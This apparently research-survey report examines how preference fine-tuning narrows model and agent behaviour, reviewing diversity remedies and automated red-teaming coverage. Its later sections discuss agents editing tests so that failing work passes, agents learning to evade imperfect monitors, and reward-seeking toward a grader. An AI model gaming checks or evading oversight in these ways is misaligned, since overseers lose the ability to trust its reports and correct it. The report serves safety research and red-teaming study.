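Other methods change the training itself. Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning weights entropy and closeness to the reference model separately, which acts like a temperature on whole responses. Its optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, where α is the entropy weight. In the earlier example of a 60/40 preference between two repairs, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 gives the less popular repair 1.7% of the probability. Setting α to 0.2 raises this to about 12%. Unlike token temperature, this method preserves the ranking of complete responses, so a broken repair that was less likely than a working one stays less likely.

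The experiments support this advantage. On the hard mathematics problems where Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO, it also beat DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. The test counted only correct answers, so it can't show whether the model regained useful methods.

GX-Chen and colleagues proposed MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), which gives good responses a reward bonus that cancels the reference model's preference among them. Suppose the reference model corrects the loop 12 times as often as it uses the library function, both repairs earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. MARA adds 0.1 × ln 12, or about 0.25, to the reward for the library repair, which makes the two repairs equally likely at the optimum. In the researchers' experiments, MARA improved both quality and diversity for language models and for models that generate molecules.

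MARA evens out the probabilities of responses, but this doesn't necessarily even out the probabilities of strategies. If an agent can write one repair in 1,000 ways and another in 10, and all 1,010 responses are equally likely, it will choose the first repair 99% of the time. The bonus also rewards unusual phrasing as readily as an unusual plan.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the developer decide what kind of variety to reward. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt and scored their quality. They used the most unusual good response as the preferred example and the most common bad one as the rejected example, then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

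The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already gone through post-training. When asked to invent a random person, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new method made names, cities and occupations 45.6% more diverse than DPO did, and also more diverse than the starting model's. Further preference training can therefore reverse some existing narrowing. In a second task, where models chose five keywords for a story, diversity rose by 74.6%. Both tasks measured the diversity of text rather than of agents' strategies. A developer could use the same procedure to train an agent to prefer a rare working repair over a common broken one, but would need a way to tell different repairs apart.

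*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) goes further by setting a target for how often each category of response should appear. Its training objective penalizes departures from that target. At the optimum, this changes how common each category is but leaves the relative probabilities of responses within each category unchanged. For the basket repair, a developer could set targets for the four methods regardless of how many ways the agent can describe each. The researchers have so far run only a preliminary test, in which a judge model sorted written answers by the cultural values they expressed. The mix moved closer to the target while training concentrated the answers on a rewarded value in another category.

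Annotation-based training, by contrast, starts before post-training, since the models learn to annotate content during pretraining. Springer and colleagues reported that their largest model recovered about 85% of the lost story diversity. The published entropies imply a recovery of about 73% for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one.

When Springer and colleagues left the annotations out of pretraining and added them only during SFT, diversity stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT. Prompting an ordinary tuned model to brainstorm or to write several stories didn't match the diversity from annotated pretraining either. The method therefore mostly prevents the loss of diversity, and it offers little help to a developer whose model has already lost it. They suggest that annotations for mathematics could name the intended proof strategy, but they tested diversity only in written responses.

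Another way to preserve options is to train a control over output variety into the model before reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) reports that such a control kept attempts at mathematics and coding problems varied during later training, while variety collapsed in a model given standard SFT.

### When instructions stop working

All the prompting methods assume that the model can still respond differently when asked. Dierking and colleagues tested this assumption by separating default collapse, where a model nearly always takes one side when the prompt expresses no preference, from steerability loss, where it can no longer take the other side when told to.

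The study used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as individualism and collectivism. It trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six such contrasts. It used SFT on all three models, as well as DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. The design therefore includes preference fine-tuning and follows the same model from before the narrowing to after it.

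At first, the models followed instructions to take either side. With SFT, they soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when given no instruction. As training continued, they chose it even when told to choose the other side. DPO and RLHF produced both effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even less steerable. The effect extended to topics not covered by the training questions.

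Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still generate arguments for it, although this ability also declined with more training. Researchers who use only a multiple-choice test could therefore conclude too early that a perspective has been lost.

To find out why the instructions failed, the researchers asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given value. In most of the failures, the model could not identify the right answer either. Only a small share looked like cases where the model understood the instruction but refused to follow it.

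The loss was easy to reverse. Llama-3.1 models that had scored near zero on both steering and recognition were briefly trained to recognize both kinds of answer. They then scored above 90% on both measures on new questions, while mostly keeping their trained default. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier training left most of the underlying knowledge intact. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that format.

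These results suggest that prompting cannot always bring back a lost option. However, the training was unusually one-sided, because all the examples in the main experiments favoured the same value. Choosing between two printed answers is also simpler than carrying out a plan. An agent might still follow an instruction to restore an old version of a program, because it names a concrete operation, even when a request for a more collectivist answer would fail.

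### Groups of interacting models

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models working together produce more varied ideas. Three copies of a model talked for 200 to 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of their conversations, as measured by embeddings, stayed close to where it had started. Online discussions between people, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range.

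The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, including different prompts, changes to the models' memory, mixing models from different families, larger groups and random disturbances. None reliably restored conversations that were both varied and coherent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one broke down into different nonsense.

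Raising the temperature gave the clearest example of wording becoming more varied while meaning changed less. Between temperatures 0 and 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance its conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The result at temperature 2 should be interpreted with some caution, because text that random is often close to gibberish, and long stretches of gibberish can have similar embeddings whatever words they contain.

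Kong and colleagues argue that alignment alone does not explain the collapse. It persisted in two models that community developers had fine-tuned to refuse less, and in a model after the researchers reduced its tendency to agree with others by 58%. It also occurred when a single model kept responding to its own output. They suggest that models increasingly retrieve and repeat what is already in the conversation. In Llama 3, the internal components that became more active over time included many that copy earlier sequences.

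This is good evidence that narrowing can happen while a model runs, without any further training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of preference fine-tuning, because the two less restricted models were also fine-tuned rather than base models. Removing refusals does not undo the other changes from post-training. Each intervention also had only three runs per model in most cases, so the tests could have missed modest improvements.

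These conversations received no outside information, whereas a coding agent gets new facts from every test it runs, and a failed test can force it to change its approach. But agents also accumulate long transcripts of their own actions, and they could repeat themselves by copying from these. In Gumaan's experiments, a base model became more likely to repeat a failed move that was in its transcript, which suggests that a similar problem exists before any tuning.

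### Recovered strategies and recovered wording

To show that a remedy recovers lost strategies, an experiment has to measure the model's behavior and show that the model used more strategies before tuning. Most of the experiments do only one of these.

| Experiment | What it measured | Compared with an earlier version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling, poems | Meaning of text | Yes, the base model |
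| Verbalized sampling, donations | Outcomes | No |
| DORA | Actions and outcomes | No |
| Soft Preference Learning, mathematics | Correct answers | No, only with ordinary DPO |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | Names and keywords | Yes, but an already tuned model |
| Annotation-based training | Content of stories | Yes, the base model |
| Brief recognition training | Choices between two answers | Yes, before one-sided training |
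| Interventions in groups of models | Meaning of text | No |

Only the recognition experiment meets both conditions, but it tested choices between values rather than between ways of completing a task. It shows that a model can retain an option that instructions no longer elicit. DORA gives the best evidence that agents have useful actions they seldom try, and the Tulu poems give the best evidence that a prompt can reverse a loss caused by DPO. Together, these results make it likely that many of the strategies missing from a tuned agent's ordinary runs are still available. However, no experiment has tracked a single strategy from regular use in a base model, through disuse after preference fine-tuning, to recovery.

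## What narrowing does to red-teaming coverage

Developers red-team a language model by trying to provoke dangerous failures. They now automate part of this work. An attacker model writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and a judge model classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. An attacker with few strategies may keep finding the same weakness and miss the others.

### Success rate and coverage

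Automated red-teaming is a search by one model for another model's failures. The success rate is the share of attacks that cause a failure. Coverage is the share of the tested model's distinct kinds of failure that the attacks find. If each attack exposes at most one kind of failure, and exposes kind i with probability pᵢ, the success rate is the sum of the pᵢ. The expected number of kinds found in n attempts is

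Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose the coding agent from the shopping-basket example can fail in ten ways, such as editing tests or deleting files. An untrained attacker triggers each failure in 1% of attempts. Its success rate is 10%, and in 100 attempts it finds 6.3 of the ten on average. After training, the attacker triggers one particular failure in 90% of attempts and each of the others in 0.1%. Its success rate is now 91%, but in 100 attempts it finds only 1.9 of the ten on average, and it would need about 900 attempts to find 6.3.

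In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 attacks on a small chat model with each of several methods and found differences of this kind. They grouped successful attacks with similar embeddings and counted each group as one unique attack.

| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Example attacks in the prompt | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a reward for novelty | 36.8% | 4 |
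| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFN | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced about 940 successful attacks that formed three groups. The attacker that only saw examples in its prompt produced about 26, which formed 21 groups. A developer who compared success rates would choose PPO and learn much less about the tested model. The group counts depend on embeddings, though, so they only roughly indicate how many different failures each attacker found.

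### Three co-training runs

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked the narrowing during training. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, learned through GRPO with a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. The defender, a smaller chat model, learned through DPO to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

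After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. Tava averaged the embedding distances between the attacks for each request and defined attack diversity retention as

retention = (sum of the average distances now) / (sum of the average distances before training)

If the average distance fell from 0.24 to 0.12 for one request and from 0.20 to 0.16 for another, retention would be (0.12 + 0.16)/(0.24 + 0.20), or about 0.64. A retention of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training.

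After 24 attacker updates, the spread in the three runs had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value, while the share of requests on which the first attack worked against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, the spread first grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so a developer who checked only the first updates would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied.

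Tava's choice of when to stop training weakens the statistical evidence. Tava had decided in advance to count a run as narrowed if the whole 95% interval for retention was below 0.75 while attacks remained effective. No run met this test after four or eight rounds, and all three met it after twelve. But Tava ended training there, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the latest intervals had fallen below 0.75 in every run. Stopping at a favourable moment can make a result look more certain than it is, and retention did fluctuate, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in one run.

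Longer attacks explain part of the decline. Attacks grew to 1.2 to 2.1 times their starting length, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals stayed below 1 but reached above 0.75, so the evidence that attacks narrowed is stronger than the evidence for how much they narrowed.

Training increased the number of requests on which the attackers succeeded, but reduced the variety of attacks for each request. Before training, the attackers succeeded within eight attempts on four to six of the 26 requests, and by the end they succeeded on all 26. They could reach every request because the prompt named it.

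Even that loss did not always mean losing strategies. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven broad families. At the end of one run, a single family accounted for 79% of successes. In another, the largest family accounted for 32%, and three others accounted for 17% to 30% each. The two runs had similar retention (0.64 and 0.62), so retention is a poor guide to how many families an attacker uses.

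### Where the narrowing begins

Tava (2026) then compared six possible causes of the reduced diversity in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The defender might block most attacks, some attacks might work better than others, or the reward might reinforce whatever has already worked. The other possible causes were the limit on how many attacks each update uses, a few very large updates, and the diversity measure itself.

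Three new runs started from the same models and random seed. One repeated the co-training, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate. The table shows retention and the share of all test attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

| | Co-training | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
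| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, so the defender's adaptation does not seem to have caused the narrowing. By update 24, the runs with frozen and updated defenders had nearly the same retention. Updating the defender seems to delay the narrowing, although each defender update was small and stronger ones might have a different effect.

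Tava found little support for two other causes. The attacks selected for each update were as varied as the full set, which rules out the limit on how many were selected as a cause. The run with half the learning rate made only small updates and still lost about 30% of its spread, so large updates were not necessary for the decline. As in the earlier runs, attack length accounted for only part of the measured decline.

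The remaining explanation combines the other two causes. Even against a frozen defender, attacks that most resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were also less varied than the full set. A reward for success alone would push the attacker towards this narrower group, and the next set of attacks would start from that group. Tava did not measure whether the updates made particular attacks more likely, or test a different reward, so this effect of the reward is still an inference.

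Each condition also had only one run. The co-training and frozen-defender runs had identical settings for their first two updates, but retention after the second was 0.92 in the co-training run and 1.07 in the frozen-defender run. The co-training run was also unusually varied at update 12. Tava's three earlier runs had retained 0.70 to 0.76 by then, and the average of all four is 0.76. The frozen-defender run was 0.27 below that average, compared with 0.40 below the co-training run alone. The gap is still large, but more runs are needed to show how reliably a frozen defender makes the narrowing happen earlier.

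The change did not show up in the distance between attacks, measured by the three-word sequences they shared, which stayed within 4% of its initial value throughout. But over the last four updates, 62% to 92% of the attacks began with the same four words, depending on the run and the update.

### Novelty without new kinds of failure

One remedy is to reward the attacker for new attacks, but this works only as well as the measure of novelty, because the attacker can earn the reward by rewording attacks it already uses. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that attacks could be far apart in embedding distance and still concentrate on a few categories of harm. Their sample attacks from an attacker with a novelty reward all belonged to one category.

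They therefore also measured categorical distance, the share of attack pairs that span two hazard categories. It is 0 if all attacks fall into one category, however varied their wording, and about 0.83 if they are spread evenly over six.

Active Attacks periodically trains the tested model to refuse the attacks found so far. The attacker then restarts from its original weights and has to find different attacks, because the old ones no longer earn much reward. The attacker reached 6 of 11 hazard categories, and the extra training added only 6% to the running time. The count may be too high, since one example is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the judge classified as specialised advice.

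Tava's defenders also learned to refuse successful attacks, yet Tava's attackers kept narrowing. Those attackers kept their learned behavior from round to round instead of restarting. But the two projects also differed in training algorithm and amount of defender training, so restarting may not fully explain the different results.

Yun and colleagues also compared coverage by training one copy of a model to refuse attacks from an ordinary GFlowNet and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then testing each copy against the other method. Active Attacks succeeded 31% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet attacks, while the GFlowNet succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks. Training on the GFlowNet's narrower set of attacks left many weaknesses in place.

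### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) learns to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward. If two attacks have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, it should produce the first three times as often as the second. Under the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1, the first would be about 400 times as likely as the second, assuming the reference model produces both equally often.

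The usual training method minimizes

(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

where π(y) is the probability of attack y, R(y) is its reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Nobody can compute Z directly, so the attacker has to learn it during training, and a poor estimate can make it collapse onto a few attacks. Stable-GFN, the method that Kwon and colleagues developed, compares two attacks at a time:

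[log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

Z cancels, and the optimum stays the same. In a test, changing only this part of the method raised the number of unique attacks from 67 to 108.

Sampling in proportion to reward, like the MARA reward bonus, spreads attempts over individual outputs rather than over kinds of failure. If many prompts expose the same failure, most successful attempts will still be ones that expose it. This could help explain why the sample attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet in *Active Attacks* also belonged to a single category.

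### Searching a grid

Quality-diversity search avoids this problem by listing the kinds of attack in advance and looking for a good example of each. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles to make a grid of 154 cells. For each cell, an archive keeps the attack that the judge rates most harmful. The styles are split among four attackers, and each attacker receives a target category and style. The reward is the harm score multiplied by the judges' probabilities that the attack has the target category and style, so an attacker gets little reward for repeating an attack that belongs in another cell.

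The table shows the percentage of cells each method filled for three tested models. All the reinforcement learning methods started from a supervised attacker.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attacker | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-diversity search | 96% | 98% | 98% |

REINFORCE, which had no reward for variety, raised the archive's total harm score for all three models but filled fewer cells than the supervised attacker. The quality-diversity method filled nearly the whole grid.

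However, a filled cell does not always contain a strong attack. On Gemma-2-9B, the reported totals imply an average harm score of about 0.62 out of 1 per filled cell. The method also had an advantage because it trained on the grid used for scoring. It still had the highest total harm score when a different model judged the attack styles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another choice of styles could change the scores.

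### Counting strategies in a hockey game

Testers of Electronic Arts' hockey game NHL 26 look for exploits, which are ways of scoring that beat the computer-controlled goalie too reliably. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against this goalie. They counted two strategies as different if the shots differed in type or were taken more than two metres apart.

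Twenty ordinary reinforcement learning runs, each with a different random seed, produced only two strategies. Nine runs produced one and eleven produced the other, even though the algorithm rewarded randomness in the agent's actions to encourage exploration. Repeating the training was therefore a poor way to improve coverage.

The researchers then trained new agents one after another and gave no reward for goals that resembled a strategy an earlier agent had found. This produced the original two strategies and eight more. When they first ran the method, six of its strategies matched exploits human testers had already found. The agents were not language models and had no preference training, so rewarding success can narrow a search even without those two factors. As in *Active Attacks*, the remedy was to stop rewarding known solutions and train a new learner.

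### The attacker's starting point

A preference-tuned attacker may also be narrow before anyone rewards it for successful attacks. Attack diversity retention cannot detect this, because it compares the attacker only with the preference-tuned model it started from. If preference fine-tuning had already halved a model's diversity, an attacker that retained 0.62 of what remained would have only 0.31 of the base model's diversity.

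The narrowing from success rewards does not depend on starting from a preference-tuned model. Kwon and colleagues built their attackers from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and PPO still produced only three unique attacks. Wang and colleagues started from GPT-2, an early base model. Both groups used only supervised training before the success reward.

To measure the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers would have to give a base model and its preference-tuned version the same attack task, before rewarding either for success, and count the kinds of failure each finds. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison of Qwen3-8B, a chat model with safety training, before and after reinforcement learning for successful attacks. The model's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained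 on, while its successful attacks became slightly less diverse. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding the success reward.

The trained attackers that succeeded more often also produced more diverse attacks, so success and diversity do not always conflict. An extra reward for diversity improved both in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed.

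Kwon and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the starting model matters. In one version of their method, the reward favoured attacks that the reference model was already likely to write, and the attacker found 20 unique attacks. When they replaced this preference with a filter that rejected only implausible text, the attacker found 108. An attacker tied closely to a narrow starting model could therefore miss attacks that it would otherwise find. But a base model might propose more kinds of attack and write fewer that work, as it does with programs, so it would not necessarily cover more.

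### Human testers, mixed attackers and explicit lists

A red team can use several attackers to cover each other's gaps. Three attackers that each find 30% of a model's failures will together find about 66% if they find them independently, but only 30% if they all find the same failures. Combining attackers that learned in different ways should therefore help more than repeating one training method, as the twenty hockey runs suggest.

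Kwon and colleagues' results give this idea some support. After they trained a model to refuse Stable-GFN's attacks, another research group's attacker still found about six unique attacks in 1,024 attempts, while a method that searches preset topics and styles found about two. But Stable-GFN itself found about seven new ones, so some of the benefit may come from making more attempts.

Explicit lists can also keep a narrow attacker from choosing its own targets. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker a goal, a specific example and a suggested approach for each attempt, and credit these instructions with keeping its attacks varied. But lists can introduce errors. On some new goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the model that wrote the instructions had changed the goal.

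Padmakumar and colleagues recommend using automated attackers alongside human testers, because automated attackers can try far more cases and may find some that people miss. People are still needed to notice failures that don't fit the list. In the hockey study, some agents scored without taking a shot, which surprised the researchers and initially caused a bug in their set-up.

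## Whether novel dangerous strategies become more or less likely

Whether narrowing an agent's behaviour reduces the danger depends on what becomes narrower. Uniform behaviour can be dangerous even if it makes an agent less likely to invent new ways of causing harm. For example, if an agent always responds to a bug in a shop's checkout program by editing the test to expect the wrong total, it has no strategic diversity, but the shop undercharges its customers every time.

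### Three quantities

"Less diverse" can refer to three different changes:

- The chance per run that an agent uses any dangerous strategy goes down.
- The number of distinct dangerous strategies it would use over many runs goes down.
- Copies of the agent act more alike, so that when one misbehaves, others are more likely to do the same.

The number of dangerous strategies an agent has and the chance that it uses one can change separately. Suppose an agent has ten dangerous strategies and uses each in 0.1% of runs. After training, it has only one, which it uses in 1% of runs. The chance that a run is dangerous is still 1%, but the developers are better off. In 1,000 tests, they would have found about six of the original ten strategies. They will almost certainly find the remaining one, and a single fix may stop it.

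A strategy is novel here if the developers did not anticipate it. The model may have been able to produce it from the start, since the RLHF optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce.

### Rare failures and testing

Suppose training lowers the probability that an agent uses a dangerous strategy in a given run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Before training, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the strategy. After training, they would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. If users then ran the agent 100 million times, it would still use the strategy in about 1,000 runs.

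Training has prevented 999 out of every 1,000 cases in this example, but it has also made the remaining cases hard to find before release. The developers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they ran 1,000 tests and found none, they could rule out only rates above roughly 0.3% with the same confidence, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 cases in 100 million runs.

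Testers can sometimes estimate the risk without waiting for a failure. With access to the model's token probabilities, they can calculate the chance of a particular harmful response, even when it is too rare to appear in a sample. They can then extrapolate from many prompts to the worst prompt that users are likely to write. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a harmful-response probability above one in a million, ten are above one in 100,000, and one is above one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts would trigger the response about 10% of the time.

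Such a forecast assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the pattern holds far beyond the data. Preference fine-tuning changes the probabilities, so testers would have to repeat the measurements on the tuned model. Testers also need to know which response to look for, which makes the method much less useful for novel strategies.

### When copies fail together

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they misbehave independently, about 10 do so each day, and the number rarely reaches 20. If they are fully correlated, all 1,000 misbehave on 1% of days and none do on the others. The average is 10 per day in both cases.

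Whether correlated or independent failures are worse depends on the harm. A company that can repair 50 damaged programs a day could almost always cope with independent failures. With correlated failures, it would have a 63% chance of facing 1,000 at once within 100 days. But if a single failure would be catastrophic, correlation reduces the danger, because with independent failures at least one copy would misbehave nearly every day.

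Correlation also makes testing less informative. Running 1,000 fully correlated copies in one situation has only a 1% chance of revealing the failure, the same as running one copy. Testers would learn more by changing the situation than by adding copies.

In the formal model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), all copies of a language model follow the same policy and face the same situation at the same time, but their actions can differ because the policy sets only probabilities. If the policy has a 1% chance of misbehaving in every situation, the copies fail independently. If it always misbehaves in 1% of situations and never in the rest, their failures are fully correlated. A policy with a 20% chance of misbehaving in 5% of situations falls between the two, and about 200 of 1,000 copies would fail in each of those situations.

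Narrowing can therefore increase correlation without changing the average failure rate. Suppose an agent edits the test in 60% of runs on half of all programs and in 40% of runs on the other half. If training pushes these rates to 98% and 2%, the average is still 50%, but copies working on the same program now nearly always do the same thing. Full correlation is an extreme case because deployed copies work on different tasks. Full correlation is also less likely between models from different companies, which can play the same game quite differently.

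### Why narrowing might protect

The argument that narrowing protects against dangerous strategies has three premises. One is that these strategies often begin as random departures from normal behaviour. A base model continues text in the style of many different writers, some careless or malicious. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes instruction tuning as narrowing this range to one assistant character. On this view, an agent that seldom departs from its usual repair will rarely happen upon a harmful one.

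Another premise is that raters penalize harmful behaviour. If they do, the RLHF formula implies that dangerous strategies become much less likely. If two thirds of raters prefer a safe run to a dangerous one, and β is 0.1, the optimum divides the odds of the dangerous strategy by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A strategy that appeared in 1 in 100 runs would then appear in about 1 in 100,000. Fine-tuning removes harmful strategies by amplifying majority preferences, which is also how it removes useful minority strategies.

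The last premise is that the KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model whose behaviour the developers have examined. If the reference model uses a strategy once in a million runs, at β = 0.1 the strategy's reward must exceed the alternative's by about 1.4 for the optimal policy to use it half the time.

There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the scenarios used in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to realistic situations and that the resulting behaviour generalized broadly. According to OpenAI, the scenarios tested traits such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction. If these traits carry over to unfamiliar tasks, training could make each run less likely to produce dangerous strategies that nobody listed in advance. However, OpenAI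 rewarded chosen traits, so the result does not show that narrowing the range of strategies caused the improvement.

### Discoveries that do not depend on randomness

Optimization can find a strategy that chance almost never would, so the premise about random departures is incomplete. Suppose a strategy requires three unusual steps and the agent takes each with a probability of 1%, so it completes all three once in a million runs. If the first step alone earns a little extra reward, training might raise its probability to 90%, which makes the full sequence 90 times as likely. If training then does the same for the second step, the agent completes the strategy in about 0.8% of runs. The strategy is then about 8,000 times as likely as it was before training, even though the agent's first two steps have become more predictable.

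*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them, including 16 newly documented accounts from the scientists involved. Some of the surprises were valuable. In Go, AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with a move that broke the conventions taught to human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some in favour of its own. David Silver, who worked on both programs, describes this as an accumulation of millions of small discoveries.

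AlphaGo Zero abandoned known strategies and invented new ones in the same training run. Other systems in the collection exploited a badly specified reward or broke a constraint that their developers thought was secure. Dharna and colleagues argue that these problems persist in models trained on internet-scale data and can worsen as these models become more capable.

A collection of surprising results cannot show how often surprises happen, because it leaves out uneventful training runs. Several of the best-known cases also come from games, where a program can play millions of times and the rules determine the winner. Language models may be different. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly made their models better at reaching solutions the base model could already find. But the solutions a base model rarely produces could include dangerous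 ones that no developer has seen.

### Penalties that catch only some violations

Raters and monitors can only penalize behaviour they detect. A rater who reads the report "The failing test passes after my latest fix" cannot tell whether the agent corrected the program or edited the test.

Suppose an agent that edits the test always passes the automatic check and earns a reward of 1. A monitor detects the edit 30% of the time and then subtracts 2, so editing the test earns 0.4 on average. An honest repair succeeds 90% of the time on an easy program and earns 0.9 on average, so the penalty is large enough for training to favour honest repairs. On a hard program, where an honest repair succeeds only 20% of the time, it earns 0.2 on average and training favours editing the test.

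An imperfect monitor also changes which violations remain after training. Suppose the monitor catches one way of editing the test 80% of the time and another 5% of the time. With the same penalty, they earn −0.6 and 0.9 on average. At β = 0.1, this gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the less detectable edit by more than three million. The number of distinct dangerous strategies falls from two to one and the monitor raises fewer alarms, but the agent now relies on the edit that the monitor usually misses. Baum (2026) therefore argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training can reduce safety by making an agent better at evading its monitor.

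Penalties can still be useful. A monitor that catches 90% of all violations would remove the incentive to edit the test in both examples, and many harmful actions are easy to see. The protection penalties provide depends on whether training made the agent avoid a kind of harm in general or only its penalized forms.

### What happens after the anchor

The KL penalty preserves the reference model's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. If the reference model edits the test in 5% of runs and raters cannot distinguish those runs from honest ones, the penalty helps preserve the test editing. The penalty also does little to stop rare strategies from becoming common at β = 0.001, where a reward gap of 0.014 is enough to take a strategy from one in a million runs to half of them.

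Developers often continue with reinforcement learning after preference fine-tuning, and that stage may use a weaker penalty or none. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewarding outcomes favours outcome-directed reasoning, so the assistant character can drift. It also suggests that instruction tuning constrains some parts of the character, such as helpfulness, more firmly than others, such as honesty. So even if preference fine-tuning leaves a model with a narrow range of strategies, the finished agent may not stay within that range.

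The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an equation from population genetics to forecast this kind of drift in a model called Beam. It found that behaviour after SFT partly predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that some habits became far more or less common. The predictions improved when they combined how often the model showed a behaviour after SFT with how much better than average the runs containing that behaviour scored.

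In a simplified version of the equation, rarity delays the spread of a behaviour with a reward advantage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the advantage raises the behaviour's log odds by 0.01 with each batch of training. If the behaviour starts in 1 of every 1,000 runs, it reaches half of all runs after about 690 batches. If it starts in 1 of every 100,000, it takes about 1,150 batches, or about 460 more.

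In practice, a behaviour that rare may hardly ever appear in the training samples, as can also happen with useful strategies. The smooth growth in the equation may then never begin. Small samples also prevent developers from measuring the behaviour's advantage. The Beam developers used their forecasts to counter visible habits such as repetitive templates and unnecessary formatting, so the method's accuracy for rare and dangerous behaviour is untested.

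A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait still became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. The trait's frequency could not change if no available action showed it. A penalty on visible harm may miss a trait that accompanies success.

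*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and change the pressures behind misaligned traits. Such a framework could eventually separate the effect of preference rewards from that of automatic checks. Experiments on dangerous behaviour have so far mostly not separated the two.

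### Pleasing the grader

An agent could score well on almost every training task by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user or developer intended. Researchers call this unwanted strategy reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking agent behaves the same as an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, each in the direction its grader supposedly rewarded, the model was responding to its belief about the grader.

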